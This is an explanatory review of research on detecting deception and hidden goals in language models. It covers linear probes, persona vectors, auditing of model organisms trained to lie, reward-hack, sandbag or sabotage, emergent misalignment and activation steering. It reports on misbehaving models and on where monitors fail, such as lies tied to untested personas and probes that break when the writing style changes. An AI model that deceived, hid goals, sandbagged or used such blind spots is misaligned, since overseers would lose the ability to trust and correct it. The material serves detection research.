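A probe learns from labelled examples. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for making these examples that many later studies reuse, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. The researchers enter a simple factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, as the model's reply, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. The reply has the same words both times, so any difference in the activations comes from the instruction. The researchers also ignore the last five tokens, so the probe reads "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false.

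For each remaining token, the researchers save the list of numbers, x, that passes between layers at one chosen depth. A linear probe multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives the score w·x + b. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two kinds of example.

Suppose x held two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (3, 1) on the deceptive examples and (1, 2) on the honest ones. The simplest probe uses the difference between the averages as its weights, so w = (2, −1), and sets b = −2.5 so that a point halfway between the averages scores zero. A new reply with activations (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, and the positive score means it is closer to the deceptive average. Logistic regression, which is more common, adjusts the weights step by step and converts the score into a probability between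 0 and 1. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared both probes with several more complicated ones, which helped only in some cases.

The researchers average the scores of all the tokens in a reply and flag the reply if its average exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the level that only 1% of replies in a large set of ordinary conversations exceed. If that level were 1.8 in the example, the reply that scored 1.5 would not be flagged, even though its score is positive. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest replies above the threshold, and the catch rate is the share of deceptive replies above it. Both rates depend on the threshold, but the AUC does not, because it measures only how well the probe ranks replies.

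Some researchers add a question such as "Did you lie in the last message?" and read the model's activations at its answer. They can also write the answer themselves. In one method, they enter "Yes" and then "No" after the same conversation and subtract one score from the other, which cancels out anything about the conversation that raises both scores.

### The early results on strategic deception

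Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They wanted to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve something. In one test, the model plays a trading program that can trade on a tip against company policy and must then report to a manager. In others, the model plays a character with a reason to lie, or deliberately does badly on a safety test.

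*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the probe's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and that its catch rate was at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate. These figures are far better than any in the rearrest studies. The probe was trained only on plain statements of fact and tested on situations unlike them.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and could reproduce the catch rate only by copying what looked like an error in the published code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary conversations, scored above it. It should have used each reply's average score, so that 1% of replies exceeded the threshold. With the correct calculation, the catch rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. Because the catch rate fell, the correction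 must have raised the threshold, which means the original one had been flagging more than 1% of ordinary replies.

A probe with a high AUC can also have a low catch rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for detecting false statements by AI agents. The probe had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a 2% false alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including those too lax to use, while the catch rate at 1% depends on the few honest cases with the highest scores. The deceptive agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed recordings of their work. The probe could therefore detect signs of falsification in the text, but it did not measure Gemini's own activations.

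### What an alarm means when lies are rare

The value of an alarm also depends on how common deception is. Suppose a model writes a million replies, 100 of them deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of the deceptive replies and 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 95 deceptive replies and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

The share of flags that are right is c·p / (c·p + f·(1 − p)), where p is the share of deceptive cases, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. About half of the New Mexico prisoners were arrested again, so the equivalent p was about 0.5. If a reoffending detector had the same catch and false-alarm rates, it would flag 475 of 500 reoffenders and 5 of 500 others, and 99% of its flags would be right. The real scan was much weaker. Flagging men with low cingulate activity would have been right 60% of the time, compared with 53% for flagging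 every man.

Forecasters of rearrest predict a common outcome from a weak signal, whereas assessors of models may have a strong signal but need an extremely low rate of false alarms. For half the flags in the example to be right, the probe could wrongly flag only about 95 of the 999,900 honest replies, or one in 10,500. A test on 1,000 ordinary conversations can't establish a rate that low, because a probe with ten times that rate would usually raise no more than a couple of false alarms.

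Probes are harder to use on long tasks because false alarms accumulate. If a probe checks each step of an agent's work with a 1% false alarm rate, and the errors are independent, a 100-step run in which the agent is honest has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

A probe with many false alarms can still be useful as a filter, and some developers already run probes this way in released products. In the example, the probe narrows a million replies to about 10,000 and misses only five of the 100 deceptive ones. A second check of the same quality, applied to the flagged replies, would leave about 90 deceptive and 100 honest ones. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag fiction about liars, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

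### Changing the style and the kind of lie

A probe's accuracy figure applies to the conditions it was tested under, and several teams have tested probes under changed conditions. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) started with probes that had an AUC of at least 0.998 and found that their performance collapsed when the writing style changed. Training on examples in varied styles restored the AUC to about 0.98, even for styles not included in the training. Developers can therefore fix this weakness fairly easily if they think of it before using the probe.

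Changing the type of deception harms a probe's performance more lastingly. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe using the Goldowsky-Dill method on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. Its AUC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. It did best on a game in which the instructions told the model to lie. It did worst, below chance, when social pressure led the model to contradict facts that it stated correctly elsewhere.

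The probe also flagged harmless fiction. In one test, the model was told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. It answered an awkward question truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

They then trained probes on instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. Choosing the best of these for each test set raised the average AUC to 0.797. But they chose after seeing the results, as Kiehl and colleagues did with their brain components, so some of the gain is luck. As a fairer check, they chose the best probe on half of each test set and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. A single probe picked in advance for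 all ten sets had an average AUC of only 0.721.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic collection of difficult cases. Cooney and colleagues summarise its result as accuracy near chance in many settings. Moustafa and colleagues used four of its test sets on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. They trained logistic regression probes on other examples of lying. For comparison, they also trained a probe on half of each test set and scored it on the other half.

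| Test set | False statement at issue | AUC, trained on other lies | AUC, trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | A claim about the model itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | A denial of information about the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm pressure, choice | A wrong answer to a question about a dangerous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | A denial of knowledge about a dangerous subject | 0.13 | 0.95 |

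These figures are for activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. Probes trained on one kind of lie do not generalise to another. This is not a measurement failure, because the right-hand column shows that the activations contain information that separates the lies from the honest replies. Decoders of human intentions failed in the same way when researchers trained them in one context and tested them in another.

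An AUC of 0.13 is worse than chance, because the probe gave the honest reply the higher score in 87% of pairs. Reversing the probe's sign would make it a good detector, but an assessor would know to do this only after seeing correct labels for this kind of lie, and would then not need a probe trained on other kinds. The link between cingulate activity and rearrest also reversed between the men in the 2013 study and the women in Allen's study.

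Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on the components of a sparse autoencoder, to test whether separating the model's concepts would make lies easier to detect. On Gemma 2 27B, these probes did about as well as probes trained on the raw activations, and often slightly worse. Moustafa and colleagues did not test their comparisons for statistical significance, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better.

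### Whether the labelled examples are lies

These scores are reliable only if the labels are correct. Whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model takes to be true, and researchers have to infer that from other replies. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai helped build the Llama probe.

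Misleading behaviour need not involve any strategy. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because someone has opened the door when it whined before. Similarly, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and the model might do so without any representation of what Alice will believe. To find out, researchers would have to change the circumstances, for example by making Alice sceptical, and see whether the model's behaviour adapts.

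Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive. A widely used test set called MASK includes an instruction that casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with stage directions about the agent's posture and voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would be most likely to write such an instruction, a common answer was an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues doubt that the response counts as an attempt to deceive anyone. Volunteers who denied holding a playing card in Langleben's scanner were also doing what the experimenter had asked.

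An instruction can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept answering as Qwen even under fairly persistent questioning. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first instruction changed the model's working assumption about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie, and a detector would be correct not to flag it.

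Some of the poor results may therefore be due to bad labels. Cooney and colleagues used a model without safety restrictions to check the labels in the "harm pressure, choice" set for Llama 3.3 70B. Its judgement differed from the label for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Errors on that scale could explain why even a probe trained on the same kind of data reached an AUC of only 0.82 in the table, but they can't easily explain an AUC of 0.13 on a set where a probe trained on the same material reached 0.95.

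Smith and colleagues consider several remedies. Researchers could look for statements that contradict what the model treats as true, without asking about its motives. They could also take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. These labels are fairly clear when the reasoning mentions a plan to deceive. But lies that don't show up in the reasoning would be labelled as honest replies, and assessors most need a probe to detect those lies.

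### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tried the second remedy. They trained 13 model organisms, models deliberately given a known trait, to hide something and deny it when asked. One kind assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "je suis allée", and its reasoning mentions the user's gender. But it denies having any information about gender if asked directly. The researchers kept only lies where the chain of thought clearly showed the hidden fact.

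They compared four detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie about trivia. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly identified. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
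| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations at the answer to that question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes and no for 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge model | The text of the reasoning and the reply | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The judge led on trained lies partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. The probe results are more informative. On trained lies, the Goldowsky-Dill probe still had an AUC of 0.75, meaning it scored a random lie above a random honest reply about three times in four. Its balanced accuracy was near 0.5 because its threshold, set using ordinary conversations, was wrong for these models. A developer who relied on that threshold would have missed nearly all the lies or flagged nearly everything.

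Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a statement that it is 95% certain to have no hidden goal. They think detectors could still contribute to a wider investigation. They also tested 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters and found that prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on a smaller scale in *Caught in the Act* (2025). Their probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason.

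### A larger training set

The newest test suggests that some of these failures came from training probes on too few and too similar examples. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, half with a false statement and half without. Nearly all the false statements can be recognised as false from the conversation itself, for example because a tool has just returned a different result. They then trained several kinds of probe, including some that combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

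They used these probes to monitor AI agents. In 14 scenarios from a test called SHADE-Arena, an agent received an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to also do something harmful. After each step, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and took the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probe separated harmful steps from innocent ones with an AUC of 0.987. Accuracy kept rising up to the full size of the training set, so more examples might help.

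Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that the conversation could not reveal. They used seven of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms and one of their own. Some models denied a hidden goal they had, and others truthfully denied having the same goal. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics. This last figure rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the bad behaviour, which the researchers take as evidence that the model does not otherwise represent itself as having the goal.

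In one experiment, researchers trained a model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and deny doing so. A probe detected the denials almost perfectly when the model's instructions described the user as a business customer. When they described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe caught only 2% of its denials of the same goal. An assessor may therefore miss a model's misconduct if it depends on a persona that appears only in conditions the assessor doesn't test.

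These experiments still favour the probes. The agents were following instructions to sabotage, the researchers set each detector's threshold on the same data they used to test it, and they kept only the model organisms' clearest lies and honest denials. The researchers also report that false alarms could be a problem in practice, especially in long tasks. To test the probes without these advantages, another team would have to apply the finished versions, with fixed thresholds, to misconduct that nobody had instructed.

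### What internals add to the transcript

As with the brain scans, a probe is worth using only if it improves on information that is easier to get, which here is the text the model writes. Another AI model can assess that text. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) proposes measuring the improvement directly by comparing a monitor's results when it is given only the transcript with its results when it is also given the probe's scores. This is the same kind of comparison as running a model of reoffending with and without cingulate activity.

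*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, which reviews this research, finds that access to internals has helped less than researchers hoped when the answer is already clear from the transcript. This is the case in many of the standard tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that the deception in their examples was visible in the model's text. Even a probe with a high AUC adds little if the text already shows that the trading program lied to its manager.

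In the agent tests, the best text monitors that did not see the agent's reasoning reached AUCs of 0.977 on SHADE-Arena and 0.976 on BashArena, while the best probes reached 0.987 and 0.980. These gains of 0.010 and 0.004 are smaller than the 0.014 that Allen found for women's non-violent rearrest, but the baseline AUCs were much higher. On SHADE-Arena, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 2.3% to 1.3%. The gap was wider at strict thresholds. For one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more harmful steps than the text monitor at 1% false alarms.

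Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors but did not combine them, so their comparison does not show how much each would add to the other. They excluded monitors that read the agent's reasoning, although these had done best in Cooney and colleagues' tests, because future models may not write out their reasoning in readable form. They also tried some of the strongest commercial models as monitors, but these did worse because their providers blocked many of the requests.

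For the hidden goals, a simpler method did as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" before either word appeared. This method needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations. It would not work on every model. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about hidden traits that nobody had trained into it, it falsely confessed about one time in five.

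Expense counted against the brain scan, but a probe needs only a small calculation on activations that already exist. A text monitor is itself a large model that must process the whole transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that a probe takes orders of magnitude less computation, so one that performed no better than a text monitor could still be worth using, because a developer could run it on every step.

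### Persona vectors

Detecting when a model is lying resembles the laboratory work on people's lies and hidden choices. Forecasting reoffending is a different task, and its nearest equivalent is using a model's activations to predict how it will behave after further training or on questions that the measurement did not include.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict character traits such as flattery and malice from activations. Their method needs only a description of the trait in words, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They collect replies that show the trait and replies that do not, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, called a persona vector, is calculated in the same way as the simplest probe. They score new activations by their position along that vector.

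They then fine-tuned models, which means training a finished model a little more on a particular set of examples. The further fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a persona vector, the more strongly the model showed the trait afterwards. They also used the vectors to identify, before any training, examples likely to produce an unwanted change. The rearrest studies could not do this, since no one can examine a released man's future experiences and calculate how they will shift his cingulate activity.

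The vectors also appear to be stable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they form early in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For four traits, a vector taken from that stage still changed the behaviour of the finished model, OLMo 3 7B. Later training mostly changed how strongly a trait appeared. By contrast, a man's score on the go/no-go task might change from one day to the next.

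### An internal warning at OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI looked for a similar signal of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

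To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million components. They measured each component's average activity before and after the bad training and selected the 1,000 that had increased most. They then raised and lowered these one at a time and kept the ten that most affected misbehaviour. The component with the strongest effect was most active on text by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in their collection.

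Wang and colleagues found evidence that activations can give early warning of misalignment by training models on mixtures of good and bad examples. They scored each model's answers to 44 questions for malicious or illegal content. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice examples were wrong, or when 75% of the computer code examples were insecure. But the toxic persona component was already clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

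This is weaker than a forecast about one agent over time, because the models trained on 5% and 75% bad examples are different models. The internal signal rose at a lower share of bad data than misbehaviour did, but nothing shows that the 5% model would later misbehave. A score of 0% on 44 questions also doesn't prove that behaviour was unchanged, since it may have changed too rarely for the test to detect.

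Another result from the same work is closer to a real prediction. The researchers trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. It scored 0% on the standard misalignment test, but the toxic persona component was more active than before. A wider set of behavioural tests showed that the model had become more likely to deceive and to undermine oversight, so the internal signal pointed to a problem that the standard test had missed.

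Searching through 2.1 million components raises the same worry about selection as Kiehl and colleagues' choice of brain components. Wang and colleagues chose their components using nine misaligned models, so the perfect separation of models in the same collection is not an independent test. But luck is an unlikely explanation, because changing the toxic persona component changed the behaviour. That component and three others linked to sarcasm also ranked among the top 100 when the researchers searched without using the misalignment questions.

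*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) is a partial replication that repeated the approach on four models with public weights. Bad training again strengthened components related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened some related to safety. This resembles Allen's test of the same brain region in new people, except that here the finding held up.

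Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, an automatic grader could recognise it, and the bad training was brief and narrow. They measured the outcome by questioning the model in the laboratory, which is closer to a second go/no-go session than to a rearrest. To match the New Mexico design, a developer would have to fix the component and its threshold in advance, score each model before release, and count confirmed misconduct over the following months.

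## Experiments that plant or alter a trait

Confirmed cases of misconduct by released models are scarce, so researchers often test detection methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular trait. They train these models, as Cooney and colleagues did, and check whether someone who knows nothing about the planted trait can find it.

Planting a trait gives researchers ground truth, meaning they know independently of the test whether the trait is there. The New Mexico researchers had only arrest records, and in Semrau's case only he knew whether his denials were true. No ethics committee would let researchers make half a group of men violent to see whose scans changed. With a model, researchers can plant the same trait in several copies and leave another copy alone, without telling the assessor which is which.

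Other experiments use steering to test whether an internal state causes a behaviour or only accompanies it. The closest evidence in people comes from brain injuries that preceded crimes and from trials of weak electrical brain stimulation.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective searched for it, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. With only four teams, the true success rate could be from about 20% to 99%. The same teams cannot repeat the test because they now know the objective.

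One technique from that study, user persona sampling, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Marks and colleagues reasoned that a model's training in secrecy may apply mostly to its own replies, so it may reveal more when it writes the user's messages. The technique requires control over the model's raw input text but no access to its activations.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar game about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One team examined ten models but could not identify the sandbaggers from inputs and outputs alone, according to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues. Sparse autoencoders and probes showed promise only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. The paper cautions that this is not strong evidence that the tools would have identified the sandbaggers during the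 game.

An AI system can also do the search, and can repeat it because each run starts with no memory of the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

Few of these experiments measure false alarms, but *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) does. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs were not trained to conceal themselves, and clearing two harmless models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged one harmless model in four would clear both 56% of the time.

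### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared white-box and black-box methods on the same models. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes the word. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, without revealing the instruction. The third answers as though it knows the user's gender, like the model in Cooney and colleagues' tests.

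A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from a conversation and the output of one detection method. The researchers compared how well it guessed with and without the method's output.

Black-box methods did best. In prefilling, the researcher writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. With prefilling or user persona sampling, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, although a random guess at the gender would be right half the time. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word. Prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

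The white-box methods included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts the activations partway through a model into predicted words, skipping the remaining layers. These methods usually helped the auditor, but less than prefilling did. Cywiński and colleagues also applied them to the original models, before any secret was planted. Those results did not help the auditor, except slightly with the coded instruction, because the original model could already read some Base64. This control is good evidence that the signal came from the secret.

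Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model asked directly for a secret word can refuse without using the word. The word then need not appear in the activations, so an assessor who recorded all of them during the refusal could still find nothing. The information remains in the weights, but nobody knows how to read it from them. Prefilling avoids this problem because the model has to continue a sentence that calls for the secret.

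### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In a much larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes tests only because it contains the expected answers.

They planted each behaviour in two ways. One was to train the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to train it on 40,000 documents about evaluators observing the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4, and then tell the model that it was PRISM-4.

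The trained models often confessed when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them to stop. One trained them on evasive answers to questions that had previously led to confessions. The other, KTO, also penalised the confessions and worked better. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for 896 runs per tool.

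| What the agent had besides chat | Type of access | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
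| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. The helper writes varied openings for the tool, runs the model on all of them, and returns the results. The gain came from this help. Without a helper, the agent did not use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

The five white-box tools helped with some models and not others. On models trained on documents and taught to evade by the weaker method, they averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering did about 11 points worse than chat on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On models trained on conversations and taught to evade in the same way, the tools made almost no difference. On models trained with KTO, they lowered the success rate by three to four points.

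Some of this contrast may arise because the researchers tuned the tools on 12 of the 28 models taught by the weaker method and on none of the KTO models. One of those 12, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, is their main example of a sparse autoencoder helping. The agent found the bias in one run out of 16 with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had picked out features related to regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent found the bias in 15 runs using text completion and in 15 using prefilling with a helper.

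Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour. The agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it used user persona sampling and a helper, because the model often wrote user messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce the right evidence without leading the agent to the right answer. On the model that put expected answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding rather than about tests. The inferential gap remained despite the agent's access to the activations, in a setting where the researchers know the answer.

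Two features of the scoring make the success rates look better than they would be in a real assessment. A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, but a company given such a list would not know which guess to believe. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. However, the researchers think that more capable agents may do better with the same tools.

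### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

Planted traits may be easier to find than traits that arise by themselves. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the models they came from. Even on unrelated text, the differences revealed what the researchers had trained into the organisms. An AI agent that could see these differences did significantly better than agents limited to black-box methods.

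This is one of the clearest successes for white-box access, but the paper treats it as a warning, because training on a single subject leaves a much stronger trace than ordinary training, which mixes many aims and kinds of data. The paper recommends mixing the single-subject examples with as much unrelated material as possible.

In an earlier version of their work, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations, and white-box methods did unrealistically well on the secret word. When they retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated examples as secret ones, the advantage disappeared.

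The way researchers plant a trait also affects how easily an assessor finds it. Averaged across all the tools in AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which type is closer to a model that has developed a hidden goal through ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore advise testing tools on many types of model.

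Emergent misalignment is an intermediate case. Wang and colleagues did not train the broad misbehaviour directly, so it was less artificial, but it still came from brief training on one subject.

Planted traits can be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers train some model organisms thoroughly to hide their planted traits, whereas a natural trait might come with no concealment. A model that misreports failed repairs, as in the earlier example, may do so openly enough for a reader of its transcripts to notice. A tool that misses a planted trait may therefore still catch a natural one, so its failure isn't necessarily stronger evidence than a success would be.

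### Adding and removing a direction

A probe can detect a trait without identifying its cause. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if a probe accurately separates two emotions, the activations contain information about them, but changing the activations along the probe's direction may not change the tone of the model's text.

To test for cause, researchers first need a direction, a list of numbers as long as the one that passes between layers. The simplest choice is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of example, as with persona vectors. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a variant. To find a direction for anger, researchers would record the activations at the last token of texts labelled angry and texts labelled with other emotions, then calculate how the angry texts'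 activations differ from the rest. They would take the line along which these differences vary most, the first principal component. The paper does this separately for each layer in the middle third of the model, since earlier work suggested that emotions are represented mainly there.

Adding a direction replaces the activations h with h + αs, where s is the direction and α is a strength the researchers choose. Removing it replaces h with h − (h·s)s, where s has a length of 1 and h·s measures how far h extends along s. For example, if s is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), then h·s is 2. Adding s at a strength of 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), which extends 5 units along s. Removing s gives (0.8, −0.6), which extends 0 units along s. Neither change affects the part of h at right angles to s.

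According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), if a single direction controls a behaviour, adding that direction should produce or strengthen the behaviour, and removing it should suppress the behaviour. Both tests are necessary because a direction can pass one and fail the other. For example, if a model has two separate directions that can each produce a refusal, adding either will make it refuse, but removing one will leave the other working.

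*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested emotional directions, including calm, hostility, happiness and desperation, in nine versions of small public models. Steering shifted every model the expected way, but by very different amounts. At similar steering strengths, adding the happiness direction raised the measured activation by 16 in one version of Llama 3.2 and by 7,591 in one version of Gemma 3.

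The paper attributes much of the variation to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions, which differs between models. The raw number is therefore not a usable effect size, and it does not mean that happiness was hundreds of times stronger in Gemma. These figures also describe activations, and adding a direction to activations is bound to move them along it, so evidence of cause has to come from what the model then writes or does.

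### Controls and side effects

Researchers also need to compare the direction they chose with random directions of the same length, because a large enough change of any kind will disturb a model. Suppose that adding a "desperation" direction makes a model cheat on 40% of programming tasks instead of 20%. If random directions raise the rate to 35%, only five of the 20 added percentage points are specific to the desperation direction. Researchers should try many random directions, since a single one might have an unusually small effect.

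Random changes to a model can affect results. Fuzzing, one of Cywiński and colleagues' methods, adds random noise to a model's activations to try to disrupt whatever keeps a secret hidden. It slightly improved the auditor's guesses, mainly because the noise made the model's text less coherent, and this text sometimes contained clues such as emojis associated with one gender. Without a random-noise comparison, a researcher might attribute a small gain from steering to the meaning of the direction.

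*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that steering often has little effect on individual inputs, or the opposite of the intended effect, even when the average effect is in the right direction. Researchers could not steer some behaviours at all. A direction found with one kind of prompt may also stop working when the prompt changes, much as probes lose accuracy on new kinds of lie.

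Strong steering also makes a model's text worse. This makes a drop in deception less convincing, since a generally impaired model may lie less only because it can't keep its lies consistent. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried to limit the damage in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They trained a logistic regression probe and steered only the tokens whose activations fell on the wrong side of its dividing line. This preserved general ability better than steering every token by the same amount. A single honesty direction found in this way reduced deception in a social game and made a model with emergent misalignment honest again.

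Herbster and colleagues also report that honesty steering doubled the rate at which an auditor discovered hidden behaviours in AuditBench. In an earlier study by Sheshadri and colleagues, honesty steering reduced the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. That study added its honesty direction to every token, and the steered models often admitted to misconduct they were not trained to commit, which sent the auditing agent after false leads. Herbster and colleagues' more selective method may explain the difference, but there is not enough evidence to rely on steered confessions until one study compares both methods under the same conditions.

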